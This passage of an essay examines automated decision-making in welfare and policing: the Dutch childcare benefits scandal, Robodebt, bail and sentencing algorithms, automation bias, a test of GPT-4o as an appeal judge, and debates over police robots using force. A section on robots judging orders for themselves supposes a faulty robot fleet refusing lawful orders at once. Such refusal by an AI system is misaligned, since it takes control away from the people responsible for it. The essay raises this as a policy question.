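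People decided on the punishment. If parents hadn't paid part of their own share of the childcare costs, the tax office could set their allowance for the whole year at zero. Suppose a family received €10,000 and paid €300 too little of its share. A proportionate rule might have taken back a few hundred euros, but the office could demand all €10,000. If it also suspected malice or gross negligence, it refused a personal repayment plan, so the family had to pay about €417 a month for two years. Parents who couldn't pay risked losing their cars and homes.

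An official free to use judgement would have noticed that many of these parents had made a small mistake or trusted the wrong childcare company, and some officials did. In August 2013, staff at the social affairs ministry reported that full repayment was a very severe penalty for parents who had believed advertisements for "free childcare" and didn't know it was forbidden. But the rule didn't change, and managers had a reason to keep it, because the tax office had received €25 million for extra checks on condition that it recovered the same amount every year by cutting incorrect payments.

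Officials also ignored individual circumstances on purpose, and they didn't need an algorithm to do it. When they suspected fraud at a childcare agency, they sometimes stopped payments to all its customers before investigating any of them. The inquiry called one version of this the "80/20" approach and described it as accepting the risk of pursuing law-abiding parents.

The inquiry blamed legislators, ministers, the tax office and the administrative courts, which had upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. The government resigned in January 2021 over the child benefits scandal, in which at least 10,000 people were labelled as fraudsters, according to DutchNews.nl's *Full-scale parliamentary inquiry into child benefits scandal* (2021). A second inquiry, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), found that the same underlying patterns persisted and warned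 that more scandals could follow.

The software made the system more discriminatory, but most of the cruelty came from a rule that officials applied themselves. A fair risk model would have spread the harm more evenly. Preventing the harm required someone with the authority to treat mistakes differently from deliberate wrongdoing.

### Robodebt

In Australia, software made more of the decisions. The Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for people who had been overpaid benefits because they hadn't declared all their earnings. It compared the earnings people had reported each fortnight with the figures employers had given the tax office, which were often only annual totals. If someone didn't explain a difference, the system divided the employer's figure evenly across the fortnights and raised a debt.

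Suppose a student earned $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stopped working and claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights. She correctly reported no income while on benefits. Her employer reported $13,000 for the year, which averages out at $500 a fortnight, so the system treated her as having hidden $500 every fortnight. The real benefit rules are more complicated, but suppose payments fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. Her supposed debt would then be

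(500 − 100) × 0.5 × 13 = $2,600.

With the scheme's 10% penalty, she would be billed $2,860, although she owed nothing. Such cases were predictable. Peter Whiteford, an expert who reported to the royal commission that investigated the scheme, writes in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that students are especially unlikely to earn a steady income across a tax year, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

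An official who asked the student when she had worked would have found the mistake in a minute. According to the commission's overview, reprinted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), compliance officers used to review about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They read the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, made the employer supply payment details. Robodebt was meant to cover 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, about 14 times as many per year, with as little human involvement as possible. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

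Even people who responded could end up with a false debt. Some confirmed the employer's figure because it was their correct income for the year, and nobody warned them that the system would then average it. By late January 2017, 76% of those who had gone through the online system had debts based on averaging. The government eventually repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people, or nearly $2,000 each on average, and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts.

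The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* quotes the Robodebt commission's conclusion that removing the human element from the scheme was "a key factor in the harm it did". That is right, but having a human present wouldn't have been enough. In a manual version of the scheme in 2015, staff handled the cases and still relied on the employer's figures to raise a debt when someone didn't respond. Before Robodebt, people were protected because officers had to look for better evidence.

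The people in charge also had plenty of warning. In 2014, government lawyers advised that averaging might be inconsistent with the law, which bases benefits on what a person actually earns each fortnight. That year the department running the scheme found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from those calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 didn't mention averaging, and falsely stated that the method of calculating income wouldn't change. Tribunal members later overturned individual debts because averaging couldn't prove them, but the department corrected only those cases and carried on with the rest.

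In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled another department while it was preparing the proposal for Cabinet, and the other had misled the Ombudsman. It cleared the four others it investigated. A more capable system might well have noticed that the student worked for only half the year, but the lawyers had also noticed the problem, and that made no difference.

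The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended, among other measures, a clear way to challenge automated decisions, publication of the rules behind them, and a body to audit them. It also wanted managers to listen to frontline staff. A police force with robots would need this last measure as much as the others, because the officers working beside a robot would probably be the first to notice it repeating a mistake.

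### An algorithm that might jail fewer people

Neither affair shows that officials with discretion make better decisions than well-designed software. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, presents evidence that they sometimes make much worse ones. The researchers studied bail in New York City, where a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant may go home before trial. State law required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant wouldn't return to court, so the researchers used failure to return as their main measure of "crime". They trained an algorithm to predict it from the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, but not race.

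Testing the algorithm was difficult because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. The researchers therefore compared judges who receive similar mixes of cases but vary in how lenient they are. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 out of 100 defendants and a stricter one releases 80 out of 100. The researchers use the algorithm to pick the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 for jail. The remaining 80 were all released, so court records show how they behaved. If fewer of them missed court than of the stricter judge's 80, the algorithm was better than the stricter judge at choosing whom to jail.

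The researchers then ran a broader simulation, for which they had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. It suggested that the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. The algorithm could do either while reducing racial disparities.

This seriously challenges the view that human discretion is the merciful option. The team also built a model to predict from the case file what judges would decide, and following its predictions gave better results than following the judges' actual decisions. So what the judges noticed in court that wasn't in the file, such as a defendant's manner, seems to have misled them more often than it helped.

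But a judge may care about things the algorithm doesn't predict. She might release a mother who is quite likely to miss court, so that a small child isn't left alone. Kleinberg and colleagues call this omitted-payoff bias. They checked some of the most likely concerns, including violent crime and race, and the gains remained, but they couldn't check every reason a judge might have. Bail also suits an algorithm unusually well because New York law reduced it to one prediction, whereas the officer outside the shop has to work out what is going on before predicting anything.

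### When judges overrule the score

The New York algorithm ran only in a simulation, but judges in Virginia have received risk scores since the early 2000s when sentencing people for certain nonviolent crimes. The score estimates how likely someone is to reoffend, and people who score below a cut-off are recommended for an alternative to prison. Judges can ignore the recommendation. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2024) compared sentences and reoffending before and after judges began receiving the scores, and between defendants on either side of the cut-off.

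The scores led judges to give longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, partly because judges were systematically lenient with young defendants, although youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending.

Suppose a judge gives a 19-year-old a shorter sentence than his score suggests. She could have at least three kinds of reason:

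- **Mercy.** She knows he is likely to reoffend, but thinks that people his age are less to blame for what they do.
- **Bias.** He reminds her of her son, and she wouldn't have done the same for a young man of another race.
- **Error.** She believes that young offenders usually grow out of crime soon after their first conviction, and has underestimated the risk.

The court record would look the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, researchers could show her the reoffending figures, which should change her decision only if she had made an error. They could also check whether young defendants of different races with similar cases get the same leniency. Stevenson and Doleac mostly favour the first explanation, because courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence. If they are right, some of the judges who seem to predict badly in other studies may be pursuing a different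 goal.

Other departures look more like bias. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), the economist Alex Albright studied bail in Kentucky, where a reform made release without a cash payment the default for people with low or moderate risk scores. Judges were more likely to override this default for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same moderate score. Officials who can make exceptions can therefore undo an algorithm's fairness as well as correct its mistakes, much as the Boston housing staff undid a rule meant to integrate housing projects.

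### Approving without checking

Virginia's judges had the standing to disagree with a score, and they had their own views about punishment. An official with a queue of cases may approve whatever appears on the screen, as the student grants officers did. Bovens and Zouridis cite a Dutch study of benefits decisions by Groothuis and Svensson (2000), which found that software improved the legal quality of the decisions overall. Most of the remaining errors occurred where the software covered only part of a decision, because officials relied on it too heavily.

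People who use a computer aid can miss problems it fails to flag and follow its advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Psychologists call this automation bias. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges, which were always right, in a simulated flight task. Some students also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, the students who had it responded correctly only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When it gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, they followed it about 65% of the time.

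More recent evidence from government is less alarming. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands with 2,854 people, including 1,345 civil servants. Participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with information that cast doubt on it, and were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. In the second experiment, people followed a prediction more readily when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants in the third experiment did not, perhaps because the childcare benefits affair had just made them more alert to discrimination.

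These results are compatible with the flight experiment, because Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared two sources of advice, and people may have trusted both too much. The students in the flight task also had to watch several things at once, which is closer to the position of an officer supervising a dozen robots. If one robot sent a request to detain the man outside the shop, the officer would see its video and its summary, perhaps "armed, ignored two orders". He could check the summary carefully against the video and still approve the request, because neither would show that the man was deaf. To do better, he would also need the sister's call and enough time to think about it.

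### A language model as an appeal judge

Robodebt followed a fixed formula, and the bail and sentencing tools produced scores. A language model can read a whole case file and argue about it, so it might handle exceptions better. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) tested GPT-4o on an experiment that other researchers had run with 31 American federal judges. The judges decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. The researchers varied whether the earlier ruling agreed with precedent and whether the defendant seemed sympathetic, which was legally irrelevant.

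The human judges hardly responded to the precedent, but the rate at which they upheld the conviction differed by about 45 percentage points between the two defendants. Their written reasons didn't mention the defendant's character. GPT-4o followed precedent and was unaffected by sympathy. Posner and Saran call it a formalist, meaning a judge who sticks to the legal rules, and they couldn't get it to behave more like the human judges by changing its instructions. GPT-4o is an old model, so current models may behave differently.

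On this evidence, GPT-4o was arguably fairer than the human judges, who responded to how likeable the defendant was. Equity is supposed to exclude that influence, so the result doesn't show that the judges had mercy and the model lacked it. The judges also left the defendant's likeability out of their explanations, so requiring officials to explain their exceptions may not reveal their real reasons.

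The experiment can't show whether the model was capable of equity, because no fact in it made the usual rule defeat its own purpose. A rule that officers should arrest anyone who ignores two orders, for example, would defeat its purpose if the person hadn't heard the orders because they were deaf.

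## Must a human being make the decision?

Even if a robot could recognise when a rule defeated its own purpose and handle the man outside the shop as well as a good officer, many people would still want a human being to decide whether to arrest him or use force. They usually argue that somebody has to answer for mistakes, that a machine's judgement fails to respect the person, that the public won't accept it, or that only a human officer can refuse a bad order. Better engineering might not answer these objections, but each has a serious reply.

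### Who answers for a mistake?

Suppose the man steps closer to hear the robot, which classifies this as an attack and fires a Taser. He falls and fractures his skull. If an officer had done this, the man's sister could sue the officer, who might also be prosecuted. But punishing the robot would achieve nothing, the manufacturer can point to thousands of successful rehearsals, and the sergeant who sent the robot can truthfully say she had no warning.

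A responsibility gap arises when a machine does harm and it would be unfair to hold any person responsible. Matthias, the critic of Arkin's governor, introduced the term in *The responsibility gap* (2004). People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does. He argued that if the machine keeps learning, neither can predict its behaviour, even in principle. Society must then either do without such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept the gap.

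In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) argued that using autonomous weapons is wrong because somebody must be answerable for deaths in war. He considered a weapon that commits what would normally be a war crime, such as killing soldiers who have surrendered. Blaming its designers may be unfair, since they built it to choose for itself and may have warned the army of the risk. The commander sent it but didn't pick the target, and the more independent the weapon is, the less fair it seems to blame him. Nobody can punish the weapon either, because it can't suffer.

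One reply is that a person of high enough standing could volunteer to accept responsibility in advance for whatever the robots do. Champagne and Tonkens propose this "blank check" responsibility in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*. A police chief could sign such a promise before any robot went on patrol. Signing would give her no more control over the robots, and jailing her for something nobody could foresee would look like scapegoating. But if she expected to lose her job over the man's injury, she would probably test the robots much more thoroughly, and she could refuse to sign.

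Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command already provides a way to divide responsibility. Police forces have ranks too. In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan likewise treat the responsibility gap as a practical problem that regulators can solve, for example with compulsory insurance. They compare a robot's owner to a dog's owner, who can be responsible for what the dog does without fully controlling it.

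Isaacs and colleagues would divide legal liability for harm by police robots according to what went wrong. If officers maliciously use a robot to hurt someone, the police should pay. If a robot malfunctions while doing a proper job, courts could presume the manufacturer is at fault, unless the police put the robot somewhere unsuitable. They mention a nearly 400-pound patrol robot that New York's police deployed in the crowded Times Square subway station. If a robot does its job in a harmful way that nobody predicted, as in the Taser case, perhaps both should pay. They suggest the police should bear more liability when a robot decides more by itself, to discourage forces from automating judgements about people.

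American victims may get nothing because of qualified immunity, a doctrine unrelated to learning machines. It prevents people from successfully suing officials who haven't violated a "clearly established" right. Isaacs and colleagues describe a man who was sitting with his arms raised when police released a dog on him. An earlier case had established that police may not do this to someone lying down, but the court decided that it didn't clearly establish the seated man's right. Almost nothing a robot does will have a close enough precedent. Isaacs and colleagues therefore propose a fund, like the American one for vaccine injuries, that would compensate victims without a finding of fault. Manufacturers and police forces would pay for it.

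A fund would pay the man's hospital bills, but his sister may also want someone to explain what happened and be punished for it. Formosa and Ryan acknowledge this "retribution gap", a term they take from the philosopher John Danaher. Human decision-makers don't always fill it either. People ran Robodebt, and the corruption findings against two of its officials came more than six years after it ended. The responsibility gap is a good reason to name someone who will answer for a robot before it goes out, and to keep it at the station if nobody will accept that responsibility, but it is a weaker reason to require a person to make every decision.

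### Does a machine's decision wrong the person?

An answerable police chief might not satisfy someone who thinks machines should not judge people at all. In *Robots and Respect* (2016), Sparrow argues that autonomous weapons fail to convey respect for the enemy, or even convey disrespect. A reply with the same title, published the same year, denies that they differ in this way from weapons that armies already accept. Firing an artillery shell at people, for example, doesn't seem to express much respect for them either.

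This reply works less well for the police, who don't shell people and aren't supposed to treat anyone as an enemy. A closer comparison is a spring gun, which fires when someone disturbs a trap. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), the Iowa Supreme Court upheld damages for a trespasser shot in the leg by a shotgun rigged to a bedroom door in an empty farmhouse. The court's main reason was that the owners would have had no right to shoot him over property even if they had been there, so the case doesn't show that force by a machine is wrong in itself. Spring guns also can't tell burglars from firefighters, a fault that a robot as good as a good officer wouldn't have.

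Perhaps respect requires that the man can plead his case to someone who knows what it is like to be frightened. This seems most plausible for slow decisions, such as whether to hold him in hospital for a week, and less plausible for the fastest and most dangerous ones. An officer who fires within a second of seeing an object has hardly considered the man as an individual. If a robot were much less likely to shoot him by mistake, he could reasonably think it more respectful to send the robot.

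It also matters who gets a robot instead of an officer. Isaacs and colleagues report that two of the New York police's early deployments of their robot dog, in a Bronx neighbourhood and at a Manhattan housing project, drew public scrutiny. If the police sent officers to rich districts and machines to poor ones, people in the poor districts would have good reason to feel insulted, even if the machines made better decisions.

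### Would people obey it?

The psychologist Tom Tyler has argued that people obey authorities largely because they see them as legitimate, and that this depends heavily on how the authorities treat them. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago, and 804 of them again a year later. They often cared less about whether they had won than about whether an officer or judge had listened to them, been neutral and polite, and seemed to mean well.

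These were surveys, so they can't prove that fair treatment causes obedience. People who already trust the police may both obey more and judge their treatment more kindly. The criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep concluded in 2017 that research had not yet established the causal link.

If Tyler is right, people might be less willing to obey a robot even when its decisions are correct. Isaacs and colleagues point out that a robot's appearance, its way of communicating and how much it does by itself could undermine trust during a police stop. They suggest that lawmakers might ban robot stops or require an officer to supervise them. But much of what Tyler describes is behaviour that a robot could copy.

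A trial in Queensland, Australia, supports this reply. At 30 of 60 roadside breath-testing operations, chosen at random, officers followed a script that invited drivers' views, explained the test and thanked them. The script added more than a minute to each encounter, and drivers who heard it had better opinions of the police. If a script for treating drivers fairly works for human officers, it might work for robots too. However, when researchers adapted the trial in Scotland, trust and satisfaction fell compared with the control areas. They later put this down partly to how the scheme was introduced to officers, some of whom felt badly treated by their own organisation. That problem wouldn't arise with robots, though drivers might resent hearing the script from one.

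What a person says must also be able to change the decision. If the man explains that he is deaf in one ear and the robot politely thanks him, then arrests him anyway because it can't change its decision, it has only imitated listening. An unjust police force could use this kind of politeness to make people accept bad treatment. Tyler's research measures whether people see an authority as legitimate, but the public also needs the authority to be legitimate.

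### When people object to machines

Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018) that people objected to machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, even when the decisions turned out well. They objected partly because they thought machines couldn't fully think or feel. Bigman and Gray tried limiting the machine to giving advice, making it seem more capable of feeling and making it seem more expert. Some of these changes showed promise, but the aversion was hard to eliminate.

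People also object to machines making police decisions. In an online experiment that Zoë Hobson and colleagues published in 2021, participants thought a police decision was less fair and appropriate when an algorithm made it than when an officer did. But those who read about an algorithm being used successfully tended to trust that decision more, and this trust tended to make them more supportive of police algorithms in general. Opposition may therefore weaken as people get used to the technology, which is worrying if a few early successes hide rare, serious failures.

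In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia found that people generally considered a human judge fairer than an AI one. The difference shrank when the AI judge held a hearing and gave a decision that people could understand, and in some comparisons people thought the AI court was no less fair. People seemed to prefer human judges more because of beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than because of doubts about whether the judge had understood the person's point of view. This is encouraging for engineers because they can improve accuracy.

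People's preferences also depend on the alternative. Bigman, Gray and colleagues reported in 2021 on four studies of hospital triage during the COVID-19 pandemic, with 2,819 people in the United States and Singapore. Participants were more willing to let an algorithm decide when the researchers emphasised racial and economic inequality in medical outcomes. Someone who expects prejudice from police officers might similarly prefer a robot.

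Participants in these experiments judged imagined cases rather than facing a robot themselves. Acceptance of a practice also doesn't show that it is right. People may want a robot to behave differently from an officer. In a 2015 experiment by Malle and colleagues, participants expected robots more than humans to sacrifice one person to save several, and blamed robots more than humans for failing to do so. If a robot waited while the man raised his screwdriver, the public might condemn it for a delay they would forgive in an officer.

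### Could a fleet refuse an order?

The danger may come from the people who give the police their orders. On November 9, 1989, Harald Jäger, the officer in charge of a Berlin border crossing, opened it to a huge crowd without his superiors' authorisation. The UN Basic Principles protect officers who refuse unlawful orders to use force. Under the same principles, obedience is no defence if an officer knew that an order that led to death or serious injury was manifestly unlawful and had a reasonable chance to refuse it.

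However, most officers don't refuse. In July 1942, the commander of a German police battalion ordered his men to round up the Jews of Józefów, in occupied Poland, and shoot the women, children and elderly. He offered to excuse any of the older men who didn't feel up to it. According to the historian Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992), only about a dozen of nearly 500 men accepted, although others dropped out once the killing had begun. A robot with a fixed ban on shooting unarmed people would not have shot any of them.

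The strength of this case for robots depends on who can change the ban. A government that wants to fire on a crowd has to persuade, replace or frighten many human officers, and some will hesitate or warn the crowd. With robots, it may only need to update their software. Joh (2016) warns in *Policing Police Robots* that armed robots would also be vulnerable to hackers, who might change the ban without the government's permission.

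A city could require both a court and the manufacturer to approve any change to the robots' rules on force. A police chief then couldn't remove the ban alone, though a determined government might control the court and pressure the manufacturer. Robots could also be built to judge orders for themselves, but whoever trains that judgement gains a kind of veto over the police, and if the judgement is faulty, every robot may refuse a lawful order at the same time. Human officers' ability to refuse orders is probably the strongest of the four reasons for keeping people, because it still applies if each robot is as good as a good officer. It supports keeping enough human officers for their refusal to matter, but it doesn't require a person to approve every reminder about a helmet.

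### Whether to build moral machines

If a person will always decide, it may seem unnecessary to give robots any moral judgement. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, put the burden of proof on people who want to build such machines. An artificial moral agent is a machine that takes moral considerations into account when it acts. They reject several common reasons for making one:

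- **It is inevitable.** Robots will work in places where lives are at stake, but this doesn't mean that anyone must give them moral decisions. A therapy dog works with vulnerable people without having to reason about ethics.
- **It prevents harm.** A lift door that might crush someone needs a sensor.
- **It makes complex machines safer.** If nobody can predict what a machine will do, people can restrict where they use it.
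- **The public will trust it.** It is inconsistent to call a machine unpredictable and also ask people to trust it.
- **It prevents misuse.** The right action is often unclear. A car that won't start for a drunk driver could trap a woman who is trying to escape a violent partner.
- **It would judge better than people.** This assumes that somebody knows the right answers, and people might lose their own moral skills if they relied on it.

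Their preferred model is Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls for speech and breathing patterns that suggest a heart attack. It informs the call handler, who decides what to do. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins want a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

Formosa and Ryan agree that a toaster needs only to be safe, but they describe three situations in which safety isn't enough: when doing nothing allows harm, when one person's safety conflicts with another's, and when safety conflicts with something else that matters, such as a patient's right to refuse medicine. In these situations a machine may need moral judgement if asking a person is impossible, too slow or otherwise unsuitable. For example, a self-driving car about to crash can't wait for advice. A car with a breathalyser but no moral judgement would still trap the woman.

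All three situations could arise outside the shop. A robot that does nothing may let the man stab a passer-by, one that protects her may hurt him, and he may refuse to go to hospital. But a robot can call an officer if he refuses, and probably in most other situations. Only a sudden movement towards the passer-by clearly leaves no time to call. So the argument supports giving a police robot some moral judgement for emergencies, but gives much weaker support for letting it make every decision it could make well.

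Robbins later suggested "envelopment", which means building a controlled space around a machine, as a dishwasher encloses the washing-up. Formosa and Ryan reply that confining self-driving cars to special zones would leave everyone else at risk from human drivers. Envelopment suits some police work quite well. A traffic robot at one junction, with a short list of violations and no power to touch anyone, is nearly enveloped already, but nobody could build such a space around the work of Bittner's patrol officer.

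The people who build moral machines are also cautious. The Andersons wouldn't let a machine act alone where ethicists disagree, but they argue in their contribution to Poulsen and colleagues that it would be better to develop a machine that acts ethically than to leave an elderly person without help because carers are scarce. Alan Winfield, who built the rescuing robots, studies machine ethics mainly as a scientific question and doubts it is wise to use such machines in the real world. If they ever became practical, he would want a public consultation first, then tougher oversight than for ordinary robots.

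Formosa and Ryan take the worry about losing moral skills seriously, and suggest that people could practise in virtual environments. The danger may be greater for police officers. Suppose a new officer handles 20 encounters a week, or 1,000 in a 50-week year. If robots take over the easiest 18 each week, she has only the 100 hardest a year to learn from. After a few years, she may have worse judgement than officers have now, even though she is supposed to correct the robots.

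### Limits, moratoriums and refusal

Sharkey would keep robots out of any role that needs moral understanding. She suggests that even a robot bartender might have to decide whom to stop serving. She rejects the idea that engineers should build moral machines and test them to find their limits. Her reasons are that developers are keener to show off their machines' strengths than their weaknesses, and that nobody needs to build a robot nanny to know it would be bad for children. Her case depends mainly on what robots could not understand in 2017. It would be much weaker against a robot that judged as well as a good officer, though she would still hold the people who deployed it responsible.

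Joh proposes a narrower limit, a ban on robots deciding to use force by themselves, at least until there are policies on control, security and accountability. She would like uniform national rules in the United States, and suggests that the federal government could make them a condition of funding for local police. She also warns that human approval may mean little if the person can't tell how the robot reached its conclusion, or has to supervise dozens of robots making split-second decisions.

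The law on force needs changing too. Joh doubts that a machine without fear deserves the leeway that American courts give frightened officers. Isaacs and colleagues apply this point to searches. An officer who stops someone may pat him down for weapons to protect herself, but self-protection gives a robot little reason to do the same. They would still give people stopped by robots the usual protections, including limits on how long the stop can last.

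The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, calls for a moratorium on all use of force by robots, including with tear gas and Tasers. The moratorium would bar police from arming robots, using them in ways likely to injure someone, or threatening people with them. The Policing Project argues that American police are too well shielded from liability, and that researchers know too little about how such robots affect people. It acknowledges that a less lethal weapon used from a distance might save someone whom officers would otherwise have shot. A moratorium would therefore sometimes result in a death, so regulators would need to review it.

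The Policing Project also wants to stop robots from obstructing people or touching them without consent, except in rescue work or to keep people away from a hazard. It is unclear whether this rule would let a robot outside the shop stand between the man and a passer-by. The robot would be obstructing him, but he might count as a hazard to her. The rule should probably permit this explicitly, since it could be the most useful thing the robot does that night.

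Williams and Haring go furthest in *No Justice, No Robots*, urging roboticists to refuse all work with American police, even on robots that defuse bombs. They argue that working with someone requires justified trust in that person, their organisation and the institution behind it. In their view, American policing began as a way of controlling workers and racial minorities and still largely serves that purpose, so even a harmless project lends it respectability. Such projects may also deter people whose communities the police have harmed from entering robotics. They would prefer to develop useful robots with other institutions, such as social services.

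This argument for refusing to build robots for the police doesn't depend on how well robots judge, so it would apply even to a robot with perfect judgement. It relies on a very bleak view of one country's police, and applying it to another country would require new evidence. Refusal also harms people. For example, if nobody builds bomb-disposal robots for the police, officers will have to approach more bombs themselves until another institution takes over the work, which could take decades.

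These positions would give the robot outside the shop very different jobs:

| Position | What the robot could do |
|---|---|
| Sharkey | Nothing that needs moral understanding, so an officer would go |
| Van Wynsberghe and Robbins | Serve as a safe tool or adviser |
| Formosa and Ryan | Make some urgent moral choices, though perhaps not about killing |
| The Andersons | Handle what ethicists agree on and refer the rest to a person |
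| Joh | A good deal, but not decide by itself to use force until rules exist |
| Policing Project | Watch and talk, but not use force |
| Williams and Haring | Nothing, if the police are American |

### Three ways to divide the work

A machine can contribute a lot as an adviser. While the sister is on the phone, a system like Corti could pick out that her brother is deaf in one ear and has stopped his medication, and show both facts at the top of the officer's screen. It could suggest approaching from the side he hears on and find the nearest mental health worker. The officer would still make the decisions and keep getting practice. This largely meets the four objections to machine decisions. Its main weaknesses are that the officer may follow the advice uncritically and would still have to stand within reach of the screwdriver.

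A robot that arrives first, under human command, would give her more distance. It could stop well short of the man, turn off its siren and show "Can you hear me?" in large letters on a screen, which would help more than another shout. It could then connect him to his sister by video. Isaacs and colleagues suggest that police could hand some calls to other services once a drone has shown there is no immediate threat, so the person in command might be a mental health worker. Where a city allows robot force, they would lock the weapon until a supervisor approved its use.

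That approval could come too late if the man suddenly ran at a passer-by. The robot would need standing permission for a few protective actions, such as warning her, backing away to give him room, or moving between them and taking the blow. Officers should wait near enough to help. Each robot in a crisis should also have its own operator, because someone watching twelve screens is hardly in command of any of the robots.

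Robots could also decide minor matters by themselves, if mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse, and people can quickly appeal to a human. Outside the shop, a robot could choose its words, decide how far back to stand and ask onlookers to leave. In traffic work, it could let off a rider who was rushing a sick child to hospital. Isaacs and colleagues suggest allowing some leeway, such as ticketing a car in a no-standing zone only after 15 minutes.

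They also point out that better enforcement may call for smaller penalties. Suppose police now catch one helmetless rider in 100 and fine each €50. The average cost of an offence is then

0.01 × €50 = €0.50.

If robots caught half the offending riders, a €1 fine would cost offenders as much on average as a €50 fine does when one in a hundred is caught. Keeping the €50 fine would make the law 50 times as harsh, even though no legislator had voted for that change.

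Robots could have more freedom to be lenient than to be strict. A robot might decide by itself not to report the man for blocking the pavement, but an officer would make any decision to arrest him. Wrongly excusing him would do little harm, whereas a mistaken arrest could put him in a cell overnight. Leniency can also be unfair, so supervisors would need to check a random sample of the robot's decisions not to report people.

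If the man calms down but still seems very ill, someone must decide whether to take him to hospital against his will. The robot can report what it saw and keep him company, but there is time to send a doctor who can examine him, hear his objections and change her mind.
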